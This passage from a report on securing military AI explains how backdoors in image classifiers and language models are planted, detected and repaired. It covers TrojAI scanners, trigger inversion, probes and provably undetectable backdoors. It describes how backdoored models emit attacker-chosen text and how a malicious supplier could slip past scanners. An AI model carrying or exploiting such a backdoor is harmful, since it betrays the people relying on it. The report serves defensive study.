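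China has a reason not to tamper with the models it gives away. Anyone can examine public weights for years, and nobody can recall the copies. A single proven backdoor would drive away the foreign customers that, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing is trying to make dependent on its models. This deterrent would be much weaker in a war, when one well-timed failure might be worth more to China than the export market.

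An army can therefore reasonably give origin more weight in some jobs than in others. A foreign state has little reason to use up a secret trigger on a model that sorts unclassified spare-parts catalogues. The headquarters assistant reads what the enemy writes and produces code that other systems run, so good test results don't make up for a developer that a rival government can command.

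## How government-funded researchers search finished models for backdoors

A tester who looks for a backdoor by trying out prompts or pictures has to guess the trigger. IARPA's TrojAI programme paid researchers to avoid this guesswork by examining the model itself. The programme assumed that the buyer has a finished model but not its training data. It did little work on finding poisoned examples in datasets because, as IARPA's *TrojAI* explains, public datasets have become too large to secure or monitor. Its goal was software that could quickly inspect a completed model and flag a backdoor before anyone used the model.

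IARPA asked for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. A second phase began in 2022 and covered more kinds of AI and added research on repairing models. Four teams, led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, built detectors until December 2024. Reese and colleagues published the final results in January 2026.

### Sealed tests on known models

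Nobody knows which models on public websites have backdoors, so NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models of their own for testing detectors and planted backdoors in about half of them. In each round of the competition, NIST published some of the models, identifying which had backdoors, and withheld the rest on its own machines. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Teams packaged their detectors as self-contained programs, NIST ran these on the withheld models, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. The detectors had to work unaided because the machines had no network connection during a run and no team member could inspect the withheld models.

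A team could submit a new version of its detector about every 12 hours and might have used the scores to tune it to the sealed test models. NIST kept another sealed group, the holdout set, to check for this. In the February 2021 image round, the detectors NIST examined often did better on the published models than on the sealed ones, which is a sign of overfitting. But they did no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams do not appear to have used the scores to tune their detectors to the test set.

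To make sure that detectors were finding backdoors and not just bad models, the testers also made both clean and backdoored models as accurate and as hard to fool as they could. They put triggers on objects where the triggers should do nothing, so that a model learned to react only to the right combination of trigger and object. Some triggers worked only in one colour or in one part of the picture, and others were a colour filter over the whole image. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* gives an example closer to military use, a red X beside a parked aircraft in an overhead image.

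At first NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9 percent chance of having a backdoor received a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a 90 percent chance. Teams responded by adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported. In the December 2022 round, one team limited its detector's output to two values, 0 and 0.92, and got the best cross-entropy of the round. Another of its submissions was better at telling backdoored models from clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 against 0.958. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, and the programme later adopted it as its main measure.

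The table covers the programme from image classifiers to large language models. The last column gives the highest score that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion (searching for the trigger) and related methods.

| Round | What the models did | Published models | Sealed test models | Highest ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether a text was positive or negative | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
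| September 2021 | Answered questions about a passage | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detected objects in images | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Detected objects, with more varied data and designs | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Steered an agent across a grid | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The scores stay high throughout, but the later ones are backed by less evidence because NIST published fewer models over time. It did so partly to push teams towards detectors that need few examples. Large language models are also expensive to train and store. The programme made only 194 of them, which were 1 percent of its models but took up a quarter of its storage.

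### Statistics from the weights

Weight analysis looks for the statistical traces that planting a backdoor leaves in a model's weights. To use it on the vehicle detector, the army would first need a library of similar detectors, some clean and some backdoored by its own engineers. A program would compute summary numbers for each layer of every detector in the library: the smallest and largest weight, the average, the spread, and often the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions. The engineers would then train a second, much simpler model to use these numbers to tell clean detectors from backdoored ones. Given the same numbers for the contractor's detector, the simple model would return a probability that the detector has a backdoor.

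The method is fast because the suspect model never has to process an image. The International Computer Science Institute's version scanned all the models in a round on PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. On question-answering models from August 2023, it took 50 minutes and scored 0.95. It did worse on the object detectors from February 2023, scoring 0.75 after 34 hours, because it extracted far more numbers from each model.

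One check can do without a library. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger can make any image look like class C, the model has to accept a much wider range of features as C than it does for other classes, and the weights in C's row tend to add up to more. Researchers at the University of California San Diego tested for this with Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier:

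Q = gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour ÷ range of all the values

Suppose the rows for five vehicle classes add up to 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5 and 6.0. Q is (6.0 − 3.5) / (6.0 − 3.0), or 0.83, which is above the usual 95 percent cut-off of 0.71 for five values. The check suits triggers that work on every kind of object, since a pattern that affects only tanks is less likely to produce an outlier like this.

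Larger models are harder to scan this way. A small network has to change some weights a lot to learn the extra rule, but a large one can spread the change over so many weights that each shift is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A large model also yields more summary numbers. If the library holds only a few dozen models, the simple model can easily pick out a number that separates clean models from backdoored ones by chance and doesn't help classify the next model. When the International Computer Science Institute's team kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, accuracy fell as the models grew. The team warned that this comparison mixed different network designs, and that backdoors may be easier to detect in some designs than in others.

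The models in the library also have to resemble the model being tested. Another version of weight analysis scored 0.96 on the August 2022 round of object detectors, which came in two designs. It scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, on the February 2023 round, which had three designs and used more varied data. In both rounds, the method had more than 100 published models to learn from.

That version worked best when the models shared a known parent, because the researchers could subtract the parent's weights and study only what had changed. Without a common parent, the units in each layer are in an arbitrary order, and comparing weights by position is nearly useless. On small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, that version scored 0.54. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.87. But sorting also discards the weights' positions,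 and it lowered a perfect score to 0.80 on one group of fine-tuned image classifiers.

The army's contractor started from a downloaded model, so the army can subtract that model from the finished one. This would help expose a backdoor that the contractor or its labellers added, but it would largely hide one that the laboratory planted before release, because both models would contain it.

Few buyers could afford to train hundreds of reference models for each design they use. A central laboratory could train them once and scan models for many customers. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told SIGNAL Media that he hoped some organisation would become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, which could help the government assess what industry offers it. Weight analysis would still give the laboratory only a probability that a model contains a backdoor. An army that wanted to reject a delivery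 or accuse a supplier would have a stronger case if it could show the trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. The tester chooses an outcome an attacker might want, such as making the detector miss tanks, and a program searches for the smallest change to the picture that produces it. If a very small change works on many pictures, the model probably has a backdoor.

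Let x be a frame with a tank in it, p the colours of a patch, and m a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the frame and 0 elsewhere. The altered frame is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The program looks for the m and p that minimise

J(m, p) = average of L(f_w(x′), t) + λ × |m|

Here t is the chosen outcome, "no box on the tank", and L is the penalty when the detector does anything else. |m| is the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ is the amount each pixel adds to J. Ordinary training changes the weights w to fit the pictures, but this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the patch, a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces J. The mask can take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so the patch can grow or fade gradually.

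The table compares three possible patches, using invented values and a λ of 0.001.

| Patch | Average penalty L | Pixels covered | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours on the turret | 3.00 | 60 | 3.06 |
| A large patch over most of the tank | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1.02 |
| A pattern close to the attacker's | 0.05 | 60 | 0.11 |

The large patch would fool a clean detector too, because it covers almost all of the tank. Without the penalty on pixels, the search would settle on that patch and every model would appear to have a backdoor. The penalty steers the search towards the small pattern, which works only because someone trained the model to respond to it.

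The tester still has to decide how small a patch must be to be suspicious. Neural Cleanse, an influential early method, compares the results for different classes within the same model. Suppose the army repeats the search for seven kinds of vehicle, and the smallest patch that hides each one covers 60 pixels for the tank and 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 1,200 for the others. The median is 1,000, and the median distance from it is 100. Multiplying that distance by 1.48, a standard correction, gives a typical spread of 148 pixels. The tank's patch is 940 pixels below the median, or 6.3 times the typical spread. The usual cut-off is 2, so the army would investigate the tank class. It would also have a picture of the suspected pattern, which it could print and test on a real vehicle.

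The search may recover only something that resembles the real trigger, or it can return scattered specks that happen to work. SRI International's TopoTrigger favoured patches in one connected piece and ran the search several times to get varied candidates. A colour filter used as a trigger breaks the assumption that triggers are small, because it alters every pixel. Other teams therefore let the search change a picture's style or internal features instead of covering part of it.

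### Making the search affordable

Searching every class separately takes a long time. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, searches each class briefly and then concentrates on those whose patches are small or shrinking fast. It sometimes returns to the others at random in case one was ruled out too soon. On one TrojAI model, the true target class had a larger patch than many non-target classes until the fifth round, so a program that kept only the classes that looked most likely early on might have missed it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with methods that search every class in full, and was slightly more accurate.

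Object detectors like the army's are slower to scan than image classifiers because the trigger may affect any of many possible boxes. Adapted versions of existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN first pushes all the boxes towards the chosen outcome for a few steps, then concentrates on those that respond most. It considers only patches with a simple polygonal outline, because an attacker has to paint or stick the trigger on a real object. This reduced the scanning time to a few hundred seconds.

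On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, ODSCAN was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for scanners adapted from image classifiers. It came first in the sealed February 2023 round with a ROC-AUC of 0.926. This is the most relevant result for the vehicle detector, and an encouraging one, because weight analysis did so poorly on the same round. ROC-AUC measures how well the scanner ranked backdoored models above clean ones, not the share of its verdicts that were right. An army would still have to choose a cut-off and accept that the scanner will flag some clean models and miss some backdoored ones.

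An attacker can also split the trigger in two. A backdoor in a model that answers written questions about pictures might need both a patch in the image and a particular word in the question. Searching the images or the words alone would not find a working trigger, so SRI's TIJO searches for both parts at once. Such a model often uses a separate program to turn the picture into a list of numbers, so TIJO looks for a suspicious change in those numbers rather than in the pixels. On TrojVQA, a public collection of such models, it raised the ROC-AUC for split triggers from 0.60 to 0.92.

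For agents that steer, SRI found a shortcut for detecting backdoors that doesn't require the trigger. The July 2023 agents had to cross a grid without entering squares of lava, and the backdoored ones headed for the lava when they received the trigger. SRI measured how much each part of a trigger-free view pushed an agent towards or away from a move. In the published example, lava ahead made a clean agent less likely to move forward but did not have this effect on a backdoored one. A detector built on these measurements scored 0.99, and 0.98 on a second set of grids without retuning. A backdoored military vehicle might similarly respond less strongly than normal to obstacles, though the agents tested were tiny and the grids very simple.

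### Why text is harder than images

A program can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether J falls, but it can't change "bridge" gradually into "river" because a text contains either one word or the other. Trying every combination is also impractical. Many of the earlier text rounds used BERT, a language model from 2018, or models like it. BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 28 trillion three-token sequences.

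Researchers get around this by letting the search use mixtures of words. Inside a language model, each token corresponds to a list of numbers, e, so the program can feed in a blend:

e_mix = a_1 × e_1 + a_2 × e_2 + … + a_n × e_n

The shares a_1 to a_n add up to 1. The program can now change them gradually, for example from 60 percent "river" and 40 percent "bridge" to 70 and 30. But the best blend may not correspond to any real word, and a program restricted to a single word from the start tends to get stuck on a poor one. DBS, another Purdue method, starts with loose blends and narrows them toward single words in stages.

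PICCOLO, from the same team, uses the blend to find likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the exact phrase. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words. It achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. These models did narrow jobs, such as deciding whether a review was favourable, so the tester could list every possible outcome in advance.

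No such list exists for a chatbot. An attacker might want the headquarters assistant to praise a politician, leave out a regiment or write a faulty program, so the tester does not know which outcome to use as t in the formula.

### Scanners for large language models

BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner for large language models, searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. Suppose someone trained the assistant to write "Sector clear, no armour observed" whenever a secret phrase appears. The training also teaches the assistant to follow each word of this sentence with the next. If a tester gives it an unrelated prompt and starts its answer with "Sector", it may complete the sentence even without the trigger.

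BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, attaches it to a set of harmless prompts, and follows the most probable continuations. A clean model's continuations should depend on the prompt. If the same long sentence appears with high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model.

The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Twelve came from TrojAI, 110 were open-weight models that the team had fine-tuned, and three were commercial OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. The tests on the commercial models show that the scanner can work without the weights if the supplier's service provides the probability of each possible next token. However, the backdoors in these tests were built to produce fixed phrases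 or sentences, the kind of output BAIT looks for.

In the sealed April 2024 round, BAIT and an SRI detector that looks for unusually well-memorised phrases both scored a perfect 1.00. By July, four teams had reached that score. The test had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that catches two-thirds of backdoors would have about a 9 percent chance of catching all six.

The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. The testers had trained each model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models had memorised the phrases. When anyone typed "mercury", for example, one model completed its trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer". The testers later planted backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer without fixing its wording. One such backdoor made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. In the October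 2024 round on instruction-following models, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6.

Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that also exploits memorisation. It prompts a model with the special markers that separate turns in a chat, which can make a backdoored model repeat parts of the poisoned data it was trained on. The scanner then tests these fragments as possible triggers by checking whether they draw an abnormal share of the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, which are far smaller than the strongest open-weight models an army might download. The scanner needs access to the model's weights. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, so it would probably have difficulty detecting backdoors that insert an advertisement.

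### Probes that watch a model at work

A scan before delivery can be supplemented by a monitor that checks each input during use. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh tested a simple monitor called a linear probe on 40 backdoored language models from the pool that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers ran many prompts through a model, some of which set off the backdoor, and calculated

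d = average h when the backdoor was active − average h when it was not

To check a new prompt, the probe multiplies each number in the prompt's h by the matching number in d and adds up the results. A high total means the model's internal state resembles its state when the backdoor is active.

A probe could score well by detecting only the last word of the trigger, so the researchers added that word to harmless prompts as well. The probe was then no better than chance on the raw input, but its accuracy rose quickly over the first few of the model's 32 layers and levelled off after about the fourth. The model therefore seems to detect the trigger early, well before it determines its response.

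The results depended mainly on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. When the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger in the training data, the best layer's probe had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the text could appear anywhere later in the answer, the average was 0.865. In the first case, the model has to start preparing the attacker's text as soon as it finishes reading the trigger, which probably makes the signal stronger. A careful attacker could choose the second method because it is harder to detect. Both averages are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the scores.

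A probe needs examples of the backdoor in action, so it can't find an unknown one by itself. It would be most useful after a scanner had recovered a likely trigger. The army could then train a probe on that trigger and use it to block suspicious inputs while the contractor prepared a replacement model.

### Using several scanners together

Different scanners make different mistakes, so they are more useful in combination. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector from the first 11 rounds and trained another model to combine their outputs. The combination had a lower cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, than the best single detector in ten of the 11 rounds. In the April 2021 text round, it scored 0.146, compared with 0.256 for the best single detector and 0.69 for guessing. Training the combined model required models already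 known to be clean or backdoored, so a buyer would again depend on a good reference library.

One of the TrojAI teams suggested using weight analysis to screen models quickly and slower trigger inversion to check the ones it flags. That would suit an army with thousands of low-risk models and few specialists. For a weapon's vehicle detector, the army should run both on every version, because otherwise a model whose backdoor the quick screen missed would never undergo trigger inversion.

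## Limits of backdoor detection and repair

An army that scans every version of its vehicle detector for backdoors will sometimes get false alarms and may miss a real backdoor. If it finds one, the army has no dependable way to remove it.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

During training, a network picks up patterns that help predict the label, including ones that have nothing to do with the object. If most tanks in the training frames stand on mud and most lorries on tarmac, the network may learn to treat mud as a sign of a tank. Researchers call this shortcut a natural backdoor or natural trojan. An enemy who discovers it can use it much like a planted backdoor, even though nobody put it there.

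Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies facilities in overhead images. Schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn that a pitch means a school. An enemy could then build a pitch on a base to make the model classify the base as a school. The enemy would need no access to the training data, and the trick might work on several suppliers' models if the suppliers all used similar training images.

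The TrojAI evaluators looked for shortcuts in a model they had trained on a public collection of more than a million satellite images. The model made fewer errors on military sites between 30 and 60 degrees east, a band that includes much of the Middle East, than on those elsewhere. Its error rate also differed for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The evaluators tried many bands and times and reported the most extreme results, which exaggerates the differences, but chance alone would not produce gaps that large. An enemy can exploit only the features it controls, and it can paint a football pitch much more easily than it can change a base's longitude.

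Natural backdoors can cause false alarms because trigger inversion searches for a small change that alters the model's output on many pictures, and a shortcut may provide one. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models drew false alarms from at least half of the teams' best scanners. These models tended to have had more adversarial training, or training on deliberately distorted inputs. Developers use it to make models harder to fool, so an honest supplier that takes this sensible precaution may make its model look more suspicious.

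The evaluators then tested whether natural backdoors explained the alarms by searching for patches that would work as triggers on road-sign classifiers. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none as small as a planted trigger worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the programme's scores, but the report's final chapter says that such weaknesses often led to false alarms. The patch experiment is the more careful evidence, but it covered only one kind of model, so the cause of many false alarms remains unsettled.

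### Where the scanners failed

A scanner that works well on one set of models may do badly on another that looks almost the same. NIST ran the scanners from each of three image-classifier rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. One team's December scanners did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Another team's scanners improved with each round, and by February some of them also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. Moving from images to text was harder, and the teams had to rework their methods substantially.

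Reese and colleagues report that many scanners still worked when the network's design or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to the developer's training settings, including the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of passes over the data. A malicious supplier chooses these settings, so it could train several versions, run public scanners on them, and deliver the one that scored as least suspicious.

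Unreliable backdoors can also be harder to detect. NIST limited its language-model tests to backdoors that nearly always worked. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute later ran the scanners on some of the models NIST had rejected because their triggers often failed.

| Round | Original backdoored models | Less reliable models | Change in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, August 2023 | Scored above 0.75 for giving the attacker's answer | Mostly scored 0.1 to 0.4 | Median fall of less than 0.05 |
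| Large language models, April 2024 | Every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time | Every trigger worked less than 95 percent of the time | From 1.00 to roughly chance in the worst case |

The April 2024 result comes from four scanners that had perfect scores on the original test and only 12 models with less reliable triggers. This sample is too small to estimate how far a typical scanner's score would fall. But a fall from perfect to chance is too large to dismiss, and the slight fall in the question-answering round shows that an unreliable trigger doesn't always hide a backdoor.

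An unreliable backdoor would be of little use for hiding a painted tank, because the vehicle detector would probably find the tank a few frames later. It could be very useful against an AI agent that runs computer commands. If a trigger works one time in five and the agent encounters it 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker may also need fewer poisoned examples to plant an unreliable backdoor than a reliable one.

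The programme did not test models with many more than 7 billion weights, models that reason at length before answering, or AI agents built on language models. DeepSeek-R1 is almost 100 times as large as the models for which there is evidence.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95 percent of backdoored models but also flags 5 percent of clean ones. The table shows the expected results for an agency that scans 100,000 models.

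| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 flagged models, 95 have a backdoor, so the chance that a flagged model is backdoored is

95 / 5,090 = 1.9 percent

The alarm is still informative because it raises the chance of a backdoor above the starting rate of 1 in 1,000, which is an invented figure. A pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 19,000, provided the scanner can catch that kind of backdoor.

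Running a second scanner with the same error rates would raise the figure for models flagged twice to about 27 percent, if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes. TrojAI's results suggest that scanners often make the same mistakes, since several teams' scanners flagged the same clean models. If the second scanner flagged half of the clean models the first had flagged, the figure would be only 3.5 percent. The follow-up therefore has to use a different kind of evidence.

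For the vehicle detector, the army should hold back the flagged version and ask a specialist to recover the trigger and test it on new pictures and a real vehicle. A small pattern that works almost every time is more likely to be a planted trigger than a natural shortcut. The army can also test the pattern on the original downloaded model. If only the contractor's version reacts, the problem arose during fine-tuning. Repeating that run from the listed frames can help show whether those frames caused it.

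If the cause is a natural shortcut, the army should still have it fixed before an enemy finds it. If the model is cheap and has many substitutes, replacing it may cost less than investigating.

Scanning is more useful for models that are already under some suspicion. If one in 20 models from anonymous uploaders had a backdoor, half of the same scanner's alarms about them would be correct. An agency with few specialists could investigate those alarms first, along with any about models that control weapons.

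### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better engineering may fix many of these failures, but not all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can plant backdoors that no practical test will detect, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The proof compares an honestly trained classifier, h, with a backdoored one, h′. The dishonest developer also keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any input and make a slight change that switches the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same result for both:

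|P(T flags h′) − P(T flags h)| ≈ 0

"Efficient" means that the test's running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model. An inefficient test might succeed, but it could take too long to be useful to a buyer. The developer can make different random choices in each training run, so the probabilities cover all the classifiers that each training method might produce.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and that testers cannot detect by sending inputs and checking the outputs, though this guarantee no longer holds if they can examine the weights. The developer adds a hidden component that treats some of the finest detail in an input as a digital signature on the rest, and changes the output if the signature is valid. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so the proof assumes that secure signatures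 exist. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. The backdoor can also be built so that further training does not remove it.

Their other result applies even when testers have the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The developer runs the correct training program on the correct data but secretly chooses the random numbers at the start. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient program. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features and a simple network with one hidden layer, but not the deep networks in modern vehicle detectors and chatbots.

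This result means that the planned repeat of the contractor's fine-tuning could miss a backdoor. If the contractor chose the random numbers dishonestly, an exact repeat would produce the same weights and the same backdoor. The army can prevent this by generating the random numbers itself and having the contractor use them. That works when the supplier only carries out a training procedure that both sides have agreed on. Goldwasser and colleagues left open what to do when the buyer also relies on the supplier to design the training.

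They also left open whether the backdoors hidden from testers with full access would survive further training. Their theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. They expect backdoors made by poisoning data to leave traces often, and TrojAI's scanners found many of them. The signature method also depends on exact digital values, which a camera, bad weather or video compression would probably change, so it would suit an attacker who can edit a file better than one who can only alter a physical object, such as by painting a turret.

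A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper analyses adding random noise to every input before the model processes it, which can mask a small trigger. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger to withstand it. Too much noise also stops the model from working on ordinary inputs.

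Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a stronger defence for problems whose correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The simplest example is a linear function, for which

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get the answer for a suspect input x, the user picks a random r and queries the model on x + r and r instead. Each query looks random by itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no predictable effect. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, subtracting the two answers gives the correct result. The user doesn't need to see the weights or know whether a backdoor exists. No comparable method is known for recognising tanks, because adding random numbers to a picture mostly produces noise.

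### Repairing a suspect model

An army may want to keep using a flagged model because replacing it would take months. TrojAI's second phase studied ways to make such a model safer, either by screening its inputs or by changing its weights.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting inputs | Software compares the model's response to a new picture with its responses to trusted ones, and withholds an answer if they differ too much | An enemy can still blind the system by showing it the trigger |
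| Cleaning inputs | Software blurs or filters each picture to destroy fine patterns | Large or smooth triggers may survive, and distant tanks become harder to see |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model further on clean data | Clean data does not contain the trigger, so the model may never unlearn it |
| Pruning | The developer removes units that seem to serve the backdoor | The same units may also recognise ordinary vehicles |
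| Distillation | The developer trains a new model to imitate the old one | The new model can learn the backdoor from the old one's answers |

Researchers have tried to overcome some of these weaknesses. In Selective Amnesia, the developer trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to classify pictures correctly. Training on a small set of correctly labelled pictures then restores that ability but, ideally, not the backdoor. Another team's method needed about 5 percent of the clean training data to distil a model without the backdoor. Both methods require data that the buyer knows is clean, which may be hard to get when the supplier also provided the data.

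TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

A repair's fidelity is the fraction of the attack success rate (A) that it removes, multiplied by the fraction of accuracy on clean inputs (C) that it keeps. If a repair cuts the success rate from 100 to 10 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A perfect repair scores 1. Different failures can produce the same score. A fidelity of 0.5 could mean that the repair removed the backdoor but halved accuracy, or that it kept accuracy intact but only halved the attack success rate.

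On road-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52 and a method from SRI International that rejected suspect inputs scored 0.79. SRI did better when it corrected the network's internal activity instead. Reese and colleagues report that score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, and triggers still worked about 7 percent of the time. The method had learned from 288 other sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and used 300 reference pictures. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 18 percent of the time with familiar kinds of reference pictures and 29 percent with unfamiliar ones. A buyer without a similar library should expect worse results.

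Language models were much harder to repair. For a round that opened in late 2024, NIST gave the teams two example models, then tested their methods on 21 sealed ones, with an hour of computing time for each. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. The 0.52 overstates how well the repairs worked, because the average included clean models, which had no backdoor to remove and lost points only if their general ability fell. Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 41 percent, but the repaired models scored only 25 percent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than random guessing.

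A later competition had better results, though its scores are not directly comparable. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), the winning team averaged 91 percent across six language tasks but only 76 percent on one of the multilingual tasks. Each score is the geometric mean of how useful the model remained and how well the repair suppressed the backdoor.

No repair is guaranteed to remove a backdoor, partly because nobody can fully test the result. If the army knows the trigger, it can check whether that trigger still works, but the attacker may have planted another. If it doesn't know the trigger, it can measure only how much the repair reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Reese and colleagues conclude that weaknesses may remain after any of the methods they studied.

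For the vehicle detector, it is safer to discard the suspect weights and fine-tune a trusted model on checked frames. If the downloaded model itself is suspect, the army needs a different base model. Input screening is a reasonable stopgap until the replacement passes its tests. Replacing a large language model takes more work, but a repair that leaves the trigger working two-thirds of the time is not an adequate alternative.

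### GARD, SABER and the work after TrojAI

DARPA's main earlier programme in this field, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt mostly with attacks that don't require tampering with a model's training. DARPA (2019) announced it after researchers had carried out such an attack by altering a stop sign so that a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad classes of deception, because existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had anticipated. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams, in what Intel described as a four-year effort.

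GARD's most useful public results for a buyer are tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed that tests defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that Armory uses. The library covers data poisoning as well as deceptive inputs, so contractors could use it to test their own training processes. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had transferred defences from the programme to the CDAO.

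DARPA's SABER programme is building a team to attack military AI outside the laboratory. DARPA points out that in most demonstrations, researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, which a battlefield enemy may lack. The programme is due to last 24 months. It starts with four months of planning, followed by a nine-month operational exercise, according to AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

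The contracts are recent and have no public results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. If the planning began with Kitware's contract, the first exercise would end around June 2027.

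SABER should produce evidence about systems like the vehicle detector, but not about the headquarters assistant. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, which classifies or detects things, and excludes language models. The programme does allow attacks on the surrounding system, such as tampering with the software environment a model runs in, which a scan of the model's weights would miss.

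IARPA's closest programme to a successor to TrojAI is BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations). The *BENGAL BAA* (2023) called for ways to probe large language models for weaknesses, including an equivalent of virus-scanning software, and ways to work safely with models that remain imperfect. IARPA's director, Rick Muller, later said the agency had chosen the research teams, according to MeriTalk.

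Research emphasis has shifted away from planted triggers. In April 2025 Muller said that IARPA wanted to study how skewed training data causes unintended behaviour, why models invent facts, and how to stop models trained on classified data from revealing it (ExecutiveGov, 2025). A newer programme from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, AI Forge, covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*. Better ways to interpret a network's internal activity could eventually help buyers find backdoors, but neither programme has published a scanner for the largest models that armed forces can download.

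## Legal bans on AI linked to adversary states

No test can prove that a model is free of backdoors, so a government may exclude certain developers even if their models test well. The United States did this in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act bans AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from Pentagon systems and from work on Pentagon contracts. For other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the act only requires the defense secretary to consider a ban, although two large law firms have described those companies' AI as already banned.

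### Two categories in section 1532

The ban is in section 1532. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides the enacted text under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The section uses two terms that are easy to confuse.

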